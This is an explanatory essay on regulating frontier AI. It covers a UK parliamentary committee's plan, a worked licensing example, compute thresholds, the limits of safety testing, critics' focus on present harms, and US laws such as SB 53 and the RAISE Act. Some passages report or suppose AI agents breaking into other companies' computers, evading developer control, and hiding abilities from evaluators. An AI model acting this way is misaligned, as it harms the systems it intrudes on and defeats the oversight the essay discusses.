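Approval regulation is familiar from medicines. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, compared AI to medicines when the committee questioned regulators in February 2026. She said nobody would dream of doing without a specific medicines regulator. The comparison supports the principle that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own product, but it is less useful for working out how to test AI. A drug has an intended use, and a trial can measure how well it serves that use, whereas people use a frontier model for almost anything.

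A government can require developers to get a licence before they release a model, before they train it, or both. Licences for development are rarer, but Anderljung and colleagues found precedents in the US. The builder of an experimental aircraft needs a certificate just to test it. Most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins have to register, assess their security and accept inspections. The argument for licensing AI development is that somebody can steal a model before its release, and that developers use models internally for a long time before selling them and may never sell some of them.

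Under principles-based supervision, the legislature states the results it wants, such as safe and fair systems with somebody accountable for them, and regulators work out what this means in each case. In June 2026 a speaker in the House of Lords asked for a "cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused" AI bill (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Principles go out of date more slowly than technical rules, but a developer may not know until afterwards whether it complied, and supervisors of this kind usually act once a product is in use. The British regulators for equality, data protection and communications told the human rights committee that they have no power to refuse an AI product or approve it in advance, according to Computer Weekly. They also said that the Equality Act already gives them most of the powers they need against discrimination, but that they lack money. They may well be right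 about discrimination, but the Equality Act gives nobody the power to inspect a training run.

The third approach is compulsory disclosure with audit. The developer publishes its own safety plan and reports incidents, and an outside auditor checks whether the company did what it promised. The state doesn't decide whether the model may be released. The frontier laws in California and New York lean towards disclosure. Disclosure is cheap and quick, and it gives the public and the courts something to hold a company to. But a company can pass its audit by following a weak plan.

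The approaches also differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under approval regulation, a model stays unreleased until an official acts, while under the other two it goes on sale unless someone intervenes. An underfunded licensing office would therefore delay releases, and an underfunded disclosure office would leave reports unread. People who fear catastrophe tend to prefer the risk of delay, while those who fear losing the race with China would rather some reports went unread.

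### The Commons committee's plan

The most detailed official plan in Britain comes from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It opened its inquiry on 13 October 2026 with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The MPs immediately put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then heard from AISI and senior officials.

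The companies told the MPs that they wouldn't release unsafe models. But their safety thresholds differ, according to SCL, a British society for technology law. The former employees described commercial pressure, as well as contracts and financial penalties that can discourage staff from speaking up.

*Guardrails for growth*, which followed on 18 November, makes an economic argument as well as a safety one. The committee uses OECD productivity estimates to calculate that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argues that this won't happen if people don't trust the technology. The £400 billion is the top of a wide range, and it is an estimate of the effect of AI, not of regulation. The committee may be right that trust would speed up adoption, but the figure isn't evidence that it would.

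The committee identifies ten weaknesses in British law. The remedies here follow SCL's account of its recommendations:

| Weakness | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harm or risk | Ministers set the limits and answer to Parliament for them |
| No legal power to access models | Meaningful access for independent evaluators |
| No independent verification of safety claims | A regulator that can require it |
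| Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | Safeguards during development and a power to pause high-risk training and tests |
| No compulsory safety evidence before release | Developers of designated high-risk systems have to substantiate their claims |
| No compulsory incident reporting | A duty to report incidents |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | Powers to delay or forbid a release and to suspend a service |
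| Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | International cooperation on high-risk releases, besides the powers above |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Clear responsibility along the supply chain and remedies for individuals |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for reporting concerns |

The committee wants the government to introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers of designated systems would have to produce evidence, and the regulator could stop them if it found the evidence inadequate. This seems closer to supervision with a power of veto than to licensing every frontier model.

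The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee doesn't think a regulator would be enough by itself. It proposes combining five approaches: targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal offences for misuse, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is close to principles-based supervision, so the plan doesn't fit entirely into any one of the three types.

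Under the plan, ministers decide which risks are acceptable, AISI supplies the technical evidence, and a new regulator enforces the limits. SCL reports that the committee thinks companies and the public are entitled to know who sets a limit, what evidence it is based on, how to challenge it and who acts on breaches. If AISI did everything, the same people would design a test, run it and punish companies that failed it.

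The committee also says that voluntary cooperation and access to talent have made AISI's work possible, and that the government should protect both. A company may be more open with a scientist than with someone who can fine it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also recommends an independent, technical AISI without regulatory powers. ControlAI would instead give AISI regulatory powers, under the government's technology department, which would at least avoid the need to build a second team of experts.

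Companies have kept models from AISI even though it has had no powers, which weakens the argument that they are franker with a body that doesn't regulate them. Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.1 is the recent example, but MPs had already found in 2024 that the institute couldn't get some developers' models for testing before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The better reason to keep AISI separate from the regulator is that a company should be able to challenge a test result before someone other than the tester. The regulator would still need enough experts of its own to know when AISI was wrong.

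### One model, from registration to reassessment

Suppose a British company called Alder wants to train a frontier model, Alder 5, under a law like the committee's. This example takes details from the other proposals where the committee's plan is less specific.

Alder begins by registering, because the regulator has to know who is training large models, where, and with how much computing power. Alder can supply all of this, but a company that wanted to hide would not register. Data centre operators are the obvious second source. If they needed something like ControlAI's compute licence, the regulator could compare their records with its register and look for gaps.

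Before training starts, Alder sends the regulator a notice describing the planned size of the run, the protection against theft and the procedure for shutting the model down. Alder doesn't yet know what Alder 5 will be able to do. It can extrapolate from smaller models, but these forecasts may miss an ability that appears unexpectedly. So at this stage the regulator mostly judges the company's precautions. It can assess the model's abilities during training, which takes months, because developers commonly save copies of a model partway through. Anderljung and colleagues suggest testing these copies. If one turned out to be much more dangerous than Alder predicted in its notice, the regulator could pause the run.

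Anderljung and colleagues pose two questions for the safety assessment after training: which dangerous abilities does the model have, and how reliably does it do what its developer and users intend? Alder runs most of the tests because it knows the model best. Suppose beginners using Alder 5 solve 60% of a set of problems in handling viruses. To judge the danger, the regulator also needs to know how many beginners solve without it. The model adds little if they manage 55% with a search engine, but a great deal if they manage only 10%. AISI could run the comparison, and the security services could advise on whether the problems resemble the ones that hold attackers back.

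Outside evaluators then check Alder's work. They need skilled people, enough time and money, and access close to what a determined user would have. A shallow audit can be worse than none if people take false comfort from it. The evaluators also need to learn about any tests that Alder ran but left out of its report. An Alder employee is the most likely source, so protecting whistleblowers is part of the inspection system and not just a matter of employment law. If Alder chooses and pays the evaluators, they have a reason to keep it happy. The regulator could avoid this by assigning the evaluators itself and billing Alder.

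The regulator must now decide whether to allow the release, allow it with conditions or forbid it. Suppose the evaluators found that Alder 5 could give serious help with a biological weapon, and Alder answers that its filter blocks 99% of such requests. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, somebody who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once, so the filter alone gives little protection. If Alder also closes an account after three blocked requests, the chance per account drops to about 3%, and the regulator has to find out how easily people can open new accounts. The committee wants ministers to have set the limit on acceptable risk beforehand, because that is not a technical question.

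Suppose the regulator allows the release on condition that Alder closes such accounts. Two months later, an Alder 5 agent gets into another company's computers during a task. The regulator needs to know what the agent did, whether it is still doing it and whether other customers are at risk. Alder has the logs but also a reason to play down the incident. The victim and the National Cyber Security Centre can provide another account of what happened. The weakness that SCL lists also covers near misses, which matter because they reveal the same flaw as an actual escape. The regulator could suspend the agents and leave the chatbot running.

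Finally, Alder gives the model a long-term memory and lets it control other software. The committee wants material changes in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use to trigger a new assessment. Alder has to report the change, and the regulator can rerun some standard tests on the public version to catch changes Alder didn't report. "Material" has to be defined, because requiring the full procedure for every small update would delay safety fixes. It might be sensible to run a short set of tests on each update and repeat the full assessment only when the results change by more than an agreed amount.

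The regulator gets most of its information from Alder at nearly every step. Its only independent sources are data centres, outside testers, employees and victims, and the design would fail if Alder could control or silence them.

### Thresholds that age

A regulator has to decide which models to cover before anybody can test them, and computing power is one of the few things a developer knows in advance. But a fixed computing threshold would gradually miss some dangerous models and cover too many harmless ones. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three every year. A model that needs a licence today because it takes 10^25 operations to train would take 10^25 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^23, in three years, and its developer would no longer need one. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, so more companies with unremarkable models would exceed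 the threshold.

Imitating existing models makes the problem worse. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 training an existing open model to copy one of OpenAI's, using the OpenAI model's answers. Later research found that the copy fell short of the original, as Anderljung and colleagues note, but the method needs very little computing power.

Supporters can reply that the threshold is only a first filter. Anderljung and colleagues proposed computing power as an initial test for governments to refine, and conceded that their own definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a statute. A regulator could revise the threshold every year and also require a developer below it to register if its finished model did as well as a registered one on agreed tests. This is probably the best available answer, but such a developer would learn of its duties only after training, too late to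 take the precautions that apply during training.

### Banning self-improvement

The activities that some campaigners want to ban are even harder to define. AISI's letter to Burnham describes recursive self-improvement as AI building more capable AI "without any human involvement", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. That description is reasonable for a briefing, but a company could get around a ban worded that way by having one employee click "approve". ControlAI's wording, AI that improves other AI, is too broad because it covers what developers already do every day.

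AI agents might write a hundred changes to the code that trains the next model, test them and recommend sixty. A researcher might then look through the list for ten minutes and accept it. That human involvement would not reassure someone who worries about control.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to prohibit the development of very powerful AI systems, such as superintelligence, but leaves the details of its prohibitions to a public consultation, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

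Vague prohibitions aren't unusual in law. "Dangerous driving" has no exact boundary either, but courts still manage to apply it. A supporter of the ban could add that the regulator can control what it can observe. It could require developers to record every change that AI agents make to a training system, name a person who understands and approves each run, and limit the computing power available to agents. Such rules would slow self-improvement without defining exactly where it begins. This seems more promising than looking for a better definition. However, courts learned what dangerous driving is from thousands of cases, and a regulator of self-improvement might have to get its first case right. It would also need inspectors inside the companies, because this work happens before release.

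### What a passed test shows

No test can show that a model is safe. Suppose evaluators send a model 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So the evaluators can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such requests. If people send it a million a year, up to about 1,000 could succeed.

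Even this assumes that the test requests are a fair sample of what people will send, but attackers look for whatever the testers missed. It also assumes that the model behaves the same way in testing as it does in use. Anderljung and colleagues say evaluators should look for the ability to deceive evaluators, which is hard to test for because a model that has this ability could hide it.

The usual reply is that regulators of aircraft and medicines don't demand proof of safety either, only that the company show the risk is below some limit. They combine several kinds of evidence and keep monitoring after approval. Anderljung and colleagues allow for this uncertainty with a separate category for models in which nobody has found a severe risk but whose assessment is inconclusive. A regulator could let a few thousand people use such a model first and expand access if nothing went wrong.

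That reply is partly right, but nobody understands frontier models nearly as well as engineers understand why an aircraft stays up. A licence for a frontier model would mean only that competent people had looked for unacceptable dangers with the methods available at the time and found none. Licensing would still be worthwhile because failing a test would have legal consequences, which it doesn't now. The regulator would have to keep companies from advertising the licence as proof of safety.

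### Who would work there?

The regulator would compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. The funding of existing British regulators isn't encouraging. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget has been £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair told MPs and peers amounts to a 35% cut, Computer Weekly reported. AISI has much more, roughly $80 million a year, according to an Associated Press comparison with its American counterpart.

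Without enough experts, officials have to rely on the companies to understand the technology, and Anderljung and colleagues warn that this can lead to regulatory capture. They suggest rotating officials between posts, consulting independent experts and making officials wait before they take jobs with the companies they regulated. But the waiting period makes recruitment harder, since engineers may not want to join a regulator if they can't return to industry for a year or two after they leave.

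Supporters have a fairly strong case that the regulator would need only a few hundred good people, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. Inspecting every use of AI would take tens of thousands. Fees from those companies could pay for the staff, as ControlAI suggests for the US. AISI has also shown that a government can attract respected researchers when the work is interesting enough. But under the committee's plan, AISI and the new regulator would recruit from the same small group. The government could let staff move between the two, though that would blur the separation the committee wants.

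### After the weights are public

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who has a copy and the necessary hardware can run the model, modify it and remove its safeguards. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. A regulator with every power on the committee's list could have done little about it, because suspending a service works only when a single provider runs it.

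The regulator could decide whether a model's weights may be made public before the developer releases them. Anderljung and colleagues think open models can be an important public good, because they make AI cheaper and let outsiders study it. But they compare a dangerous model to a newly discovered software flaw, which researchers keep quiet about until the manufacturer has had time to fix it. The regulator could likewise delay publication until testers had tried to remove the model's safeguards and seen what it would do without them. Since thieves can also publish a model's weights, the regulator would have to check a developer's security from the start of training.

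None of this binds developers abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most of the firms behind the most advanced models are headquartered in the US or China, and is particularly concerned about Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adopt. A British regulator could forbid British firms to sell services that use a particular model, but it couldn't stop people from downloading it. The committee therefore wants ministers to publish their aims for the UK's G20 presidency within three months, including cooperation on high-risk releases, and insists that domestic safeguards shouldn't wait for an agreement.

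The remaining option is to make the dangerous ability less useful. Companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers request, whichever model the customer used. Defenders can use the same AI to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers exploit them. These measures take time, and delaying a model's release can provide some. According to Anderljung and colleagues, developers commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one or two years. If that still holds, a regulator that blocked a dangerous model could expect another developer to produce a similar one within a year or two, and the value of blocking it would depend on what defenders had done in the meantime.

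## What do critics say such laws overlook?

Most of the powers in these plans would apply to a few very large models, often before anyone outside the developer had used them. Critics would rather start with the systems that already help decide who gets a job interview or a welfare payment.

They made this case before most legislators took an interest in AI catastrophes. Buolamwini (2019), a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, told the US House science committee that people couldn't avoid AI by not using it. A neighbour might install a device with facial recognition, or an employer might screen their CVs with an undisclosed tool. She said that researchers had already shown automated decision systems to be biased, and that these systems often marginalised the same communities further.

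The critique became a reply to AI safety campaigners in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter cited a paper on the dangers of large language models, and several people who wrote it objected, including Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and the linguist Emily Bender. In a statement for DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they complained that it addressed none of the harms already under way, and named worker exploitation, data theft, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quoted Mitchell as saying, "Ignoring active harms right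 now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Two months later, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The journal *Nature* responded with an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) quote the editorial to answer it.

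The dispute intensified again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon was sincere but thinks journalists should have questioned him harder. Ball says AI does urgently need legislation, because of dangers such as fraud, AI-generated images of child abuse and deepfakes that undermine democracy.

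### The argument at full strength

These authors' best points form a single argument, though none of them makes all of it. Researchers have studied the harms of existing systems for about a decade and already know how to tackle many of them. A legislature has limited time, and if it spends that time on a disaster that may never happen, the people whom AI is already harming have to wait.

Those people tend to have little power, which makes the delay worse. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, points to low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people, among others. In an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that waiting until the most privileged person in the world is threatened implies that the threats to everybody else don't matter until then.

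Buolamwini also disputes the idea that only future AI could kill large numbers of people. In *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, she told Strickland that AI systems can kill people slowly by keeping them from health care, housing and economic opportunity. A catastrophic-risk law that covers only single events would miss such deaths, however many there were.

In 2023 a group of organisations and researchers who attended the UK's AI Safety Summit argued, in a joint statement published by the AI Now Institute, that society will be underprepared for future problems without the institutions, laws and powers it needs for present ones. This may be the critics' best point, because it holds even if the catastrophes are real. For example, a regulator that had spent five years investigating hiring software would know how to demand documents, protect whistleblowers and defend a fine in court. It would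 still know little about securing a training run against thieves, so the argument supports starting with present harms but not dealing only with them.

### What the critics want instead

The summit statement is the closest thing to a shared programme. The signatories want governments to begin by properly enforcing the laws that already apply, and to add new rules where those laws fall short. Together with the demands of Gebru and others, the programme looks roughly like this:

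- Independent testing of AI systems at every stage of development and use, on terms that regulators and researchers set.
- Disclosure of training data and model designs, and a rule that people must always be able to tell when they are looking at synthetic media.
- Legal liability for the companies that build and deploy AI, with ways for people to get redress.
- Powers for regulators to penalise companies.
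- Protection against exploitative labour practices, including for the people who filter disturbing material out of AI systems.

Costanza-Chock, who directs research at the Algorithmic Justice League, also calls for regulatory agencies, outside auditors and bans on using AI in some areas.

Much of this resembles what the Commons business committee wants for frontier models. The signatories also reject voluntary measures, and they say companies can't be relied on to assess their own systems. One of them, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is a think tank that works on extreme risks. The main difference is that the signatories want evaluators to examine a system where people actually use it, and to ask whether AI is the right tool in the first place. A frontier licence wouldn't establish that, because a model could pass every test for bioweapons and still be a bad way to decide who gets disability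 benefits.

### The harms they mean

The critics' essays describe harms more than they quantify them. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Alex Hanna, who directs research at Gebru's institute, list wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. They also list routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. They give no figures for any of these harms.

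Many of these harms are hard to count because victims often don't know that software was involved, which is also why few applicants sue over hiring tools. The Workday case shows how many people one supplier's tools may affect, but not how many the software wrongly rejected. The summit signatories mention automated systems that determine access to social benefits, but a refusal letter may not show whether a person or a program made the mistake.

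Hanna and Bender's list does not include chatbot-linked self-harm, now one of the most prominent present harms. A law limited to the harms they listed would not have covered it.

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two Oxford professors, include damage to the environment. In their article for the Oxford Internet Institute, they put the water that a medium-sized data centre needs for cooling at an estimated 360,000 gallons a day. They concede that nobody can be sure of the full impact, because the necessary data isn't public. Other critics are less worried. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, call the carbon emissions of AI minuscule compared with those of computing as a whole, though they wrote before much of the recent boom in data centres. (Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google.)

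### From a wrong match to a missing remedy

Facial recognition shows how a software error can become a harm that nobody corrects. Buolamwini co-wrote a study of Rekognition, a facial recognition program that Amazon was marketing to police departments. According to The New Republic's *Who Gets a Say in Our Dystopian Tech Future?*, the program mistook women for men 19% of the time and darker-skinned women for men 31% of the time, but did well on lighter-skinned men. Amazon called the study misleading.

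These figures are several years old, and they measure how well the program guessed a person's sex. Police usually want to know whether a face from a camera matches one in a database, so 31% isn't a rate of false arrests. But the study shows that a program can work well for one group and badly for another, which an average would hide.

Suppose the police search a million driving-licence photos for a shoplifter who isn't among them, using software that wrongly matches one photo in 100,000. The search returns about ten innocent people. A detective picks the closest match, a woman who lives near the shop, and puts her photo in a line-up. The shop assistant chooses her, and the police arrest her. The assistant's choice doesn't independently confirm the match, because the software picked the woman out for her resemblance to the thief.

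After they let her go, she may struggle to find anyone to hold responsible. The police can say a witness identified her. The supplier can say its software only suggests leads and officers make the decisions, much as Workday says its customers decide whom to hire. If nobody tells her about the search, she won't know there is a software error to challenge. And if prosecutors drop the charge, no court will examine the match.

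The critics' programme would help her by requiring disclosure of the search, which would let her challenge it. Testing the software in real investigations might reveal the problem with the line-up, and a liability rule could settle whether the police or the supplier should pay. A wrongly refused benefit claim can raise similar problems, but the claimant may also have nothing to live on in the meantime.

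### Four claims that can come apart

The blind-spot critique combines four claims, about scope, attention, evidence and interests. Any of them could be true while the others are false.

Critics argue that the definitions in frontier AI laws exclude present harms. For instance, a licence required only for models trained with at least 10^25 operations wouldn't cover a small program that ranks job applicants, even if it ranked them unfairly. Richards and colleagues worry that such laws could also interfere with other rules. A limit on publishing models and datasets might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies dominate the market.

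According to the attention claim, concern about catastrophe takes time, money and political interest away from present harms. A law's scope doesn't settle whether this is true. A regulator with a very broad remit could still spend nearly its whole budget on bioweapons, and a legislature that passed a narrow law could also pass a separate one on deepfakes.

In an extract from her book, which appears in AIPressRoom's *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, Buolamwini says that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and legislators' attention. Gebru similarly told CNN that the focus on future autonomous machines and geopolitical rivalry leaves discrimination and opaque decisions in the background, according to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*. A writer for the news site Talking Points Memo worries instead that talk of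 extinction distracts people from disasters that fall short of it, a concern many AI safety researchers could share.

Richards and colleagues give the fullest version of this criticism. They note that governments pass a limited number of laws each year and that researchers can't study every risk at once. They also claim that putting existential risk first may impair work on known risks, but not the other way round. This doesn't follow from limited attention alone, since time spent on hiring software also can't be spent on pandemics. Their better argument is that work on present problems can also make extinction less likely. For example, a superintelligent system might need to manipulate people into building things for it, and defences against today's AI-assisted scams could make that harder.

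Critics say that governments shouldn't base laws on harms for which there is no data. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) describes the extinction argument as "hypotheticals stacked on hypotheticals", because it assumes first that current methods will lead to AI that surpasses people in every domain, and then that such AI might kill everyone. Ball says that Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk seems "plucked out of thin air". Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* says that nobody has a framework for assigning such probabilities.

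Hanna and Bender criticize the quality of the research. They say too much of it comes from companies or industry-funded academics, and that outsiders can't check OpenAI's claims about its models because the company won't release the training data. If so, this is a good reason to distrust the claims, but it is also a reason to make companies disclose more.

Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritizing extinction risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. On this reasoning, extinction outranks every ordinary problem, however unlikely it is, because an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. This is a strong objection to anyone who treats extinction as an infinite loss. But it doesn't apply to the earlier argument about liability, where the loss was finite and the case for the precaution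 depended on its probability.

These critics also expect people to see an existential threat coming. AI depends on humans for electricity, chips and repairs, so a system could not get rid of us and keep running unless the economy could run without us. Automating that much work would take a long time, and they think each major step would give people a chance to intervene. This argument for waiting depends on people noticing the steps and being willing to act.

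Some critics argue that talk of catastrophe serves AI companies' interests. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders say their products could end humanity, they are also saying that their work deserves unprecedented investment. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru says that executives market their systems as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation so that they won't be liable under existing laws for faulty products. She calls the result regulatory capture.

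Ball doesn't think the warnings are purely cynical, but he objects that they shift responsibility from companies to machines. Many reports said that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue" when it broke into Hugging Face. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. On this account, the breach was a security failure at OpenAI, and the company should answer for it.

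People who warn about AI could benefit from their warnings even if the warnings are accurate. Companies that sell fire doors, for example, benefit when customers worry about fires, but fires are still a real danger.

Critics have also asked why people who believe the warnings keep building AI. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that industry leaders who think existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres. The question remains awkward for the companies, but it is a weaker objection to the wider movement now that Coxon has resigned and the Sanders–Casar bill proposes to pause advanced AI development.

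### Do the critics oppose AI laws?

People often confuse the blind-spot critique with two other positions: that AI needs no new law, and that a catastrophe is impossible. Donald Trump comes close to holding both. In September 2026 he called fears about AI a "hoax" and said that the only guardrail anybody needed was a strong and smart president, according to Gulf News' *Sanders says AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons*. Most of the critics want more regulation, and they disagree among themselves about catastrophe:

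| Who | New AI rules? | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| DAIR statement | Yes, on transparency, accountability and labour | A hypothetical risk that distracts from actual harms |
| Hanna and Bender | Yes, based on independent research | Extinction is a fantasy |
| AI Now Institute statement | Yes, after enforcing existing law | Leaves the question open |
| Buolamwini | Yes, including a ban on lethal autonomous weapons | Isn't opposed to preventing "fatal AI systems" |
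| Richards and colleagues | Yes, on transparency and inappropriate uses | Extinction is very unlikely but possible |
| Ball | Yes, urgently | Doubts extinction but accepts that malicious people could cause havoc with AI |
| Trump | No | A hoax |

Ball's position is less dismissive than the title of his September essay suggests. In an article for Prospect, he accepts that malicious people could use AI to disrupt essential internet services or even help build biological weapons, though he thinks the latter could be hard in practice. Someone could agree with all this and still vote for a law on AI-aided bioweapons.

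According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, Gebru says that politicians write AI bills on the basis of press releases instead of asking expert mathematicians, and that the time between a technical announcement and a bill from Bernie Sanders keeps shrinking. On this view, the resulting laws are badly drafted. The complaint has some support, since Sanders and Casar had to rewrite their definition of superintelligence. But Gebru is objecting to hasty drafting rather than to regulation itself, which the statement she co-wrote in 2023 called for.

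Few critics say that a catastrophe can't happen. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* comes close, arguing that language models can't decide to wipe out humanity because they have no mind. But it accepts that people could use AI in autonomous weapons or to design weapons of mass destruction. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon but finds Coxon's account of the companies disconcerting and plausible.

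Hanna and Bender, the most dismissive critics, wrote that language models can't reason and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that give random answers to questions. That part of their case has aged badly, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in July 2026. Their argument about wrongful arrests and deepfakes doesn't depend on the comparison, though, since software that can't reason can still get somebody arrested.

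## Do laws on frontier AI leave present harms uncovered?

The critics' claim about scope is the easiest of the four to check, because the definitions in frontier AI laws are short and public. Several later laws and bills use the definitions in California's SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first frontier AI safety law in the US, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

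SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the Sanders–Casar bill. Most of its duties fall only on developers whose revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Those duties concern "catastrophic risk", which has to meet three conditions in the text that appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025):

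1. The model could foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property.
2. All of this harm would come from a single incident.
3. In that incident, the model would do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

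A large developer must publish a plan for managing such risks and follow it. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and, about every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of any such company's annual revenue. SB 53 also protects safety staff who report serious dangers, but it gives no official the power to stop a release.

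The definitions in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are almost word for word the same. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a second violation can cost $3 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will collect the reports and charge developers for its running costs. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

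The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher than the final act. It required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disaster (Salib, 2025, *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*). The final act mainly requires companies to follow their own plans. It also omits third-party audits and whistleblower protections (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*), and its maximum penalties are a tenth of those in the earlier version (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

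Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists it with the other two among the state laws that her federal draft would "federalize", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released that draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. It has the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Licensed auditors would check large developers every six months, with full access to their records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

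The two then split the draft into smaller bills, because as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it whole, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

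In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 10 September, Gold expected the bill as early as the following week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). A day later, she wrote of a "rocky road ahead" after Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, raised concerns (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).

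| Law or bill | Who has the main duties | Harm | Strongest sanction | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York | The same | The same | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
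| Great American AI Act draft | Developers of the most powerful models with revenue above $500 million | The same thresholds | $1 million per violation per day | Split up; Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill | Developers of the most advanced models | "Catastrophic risks", with biological and nuclear threats as examples | Power to block a release | Not law; no text by mid-September |

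According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic has privately sent members of Congress a draft bill that uses the same thresholds. The bill would let the government halt a model only for a near-term risk above 50 people or $1 billion, and only by asking a federal judge.

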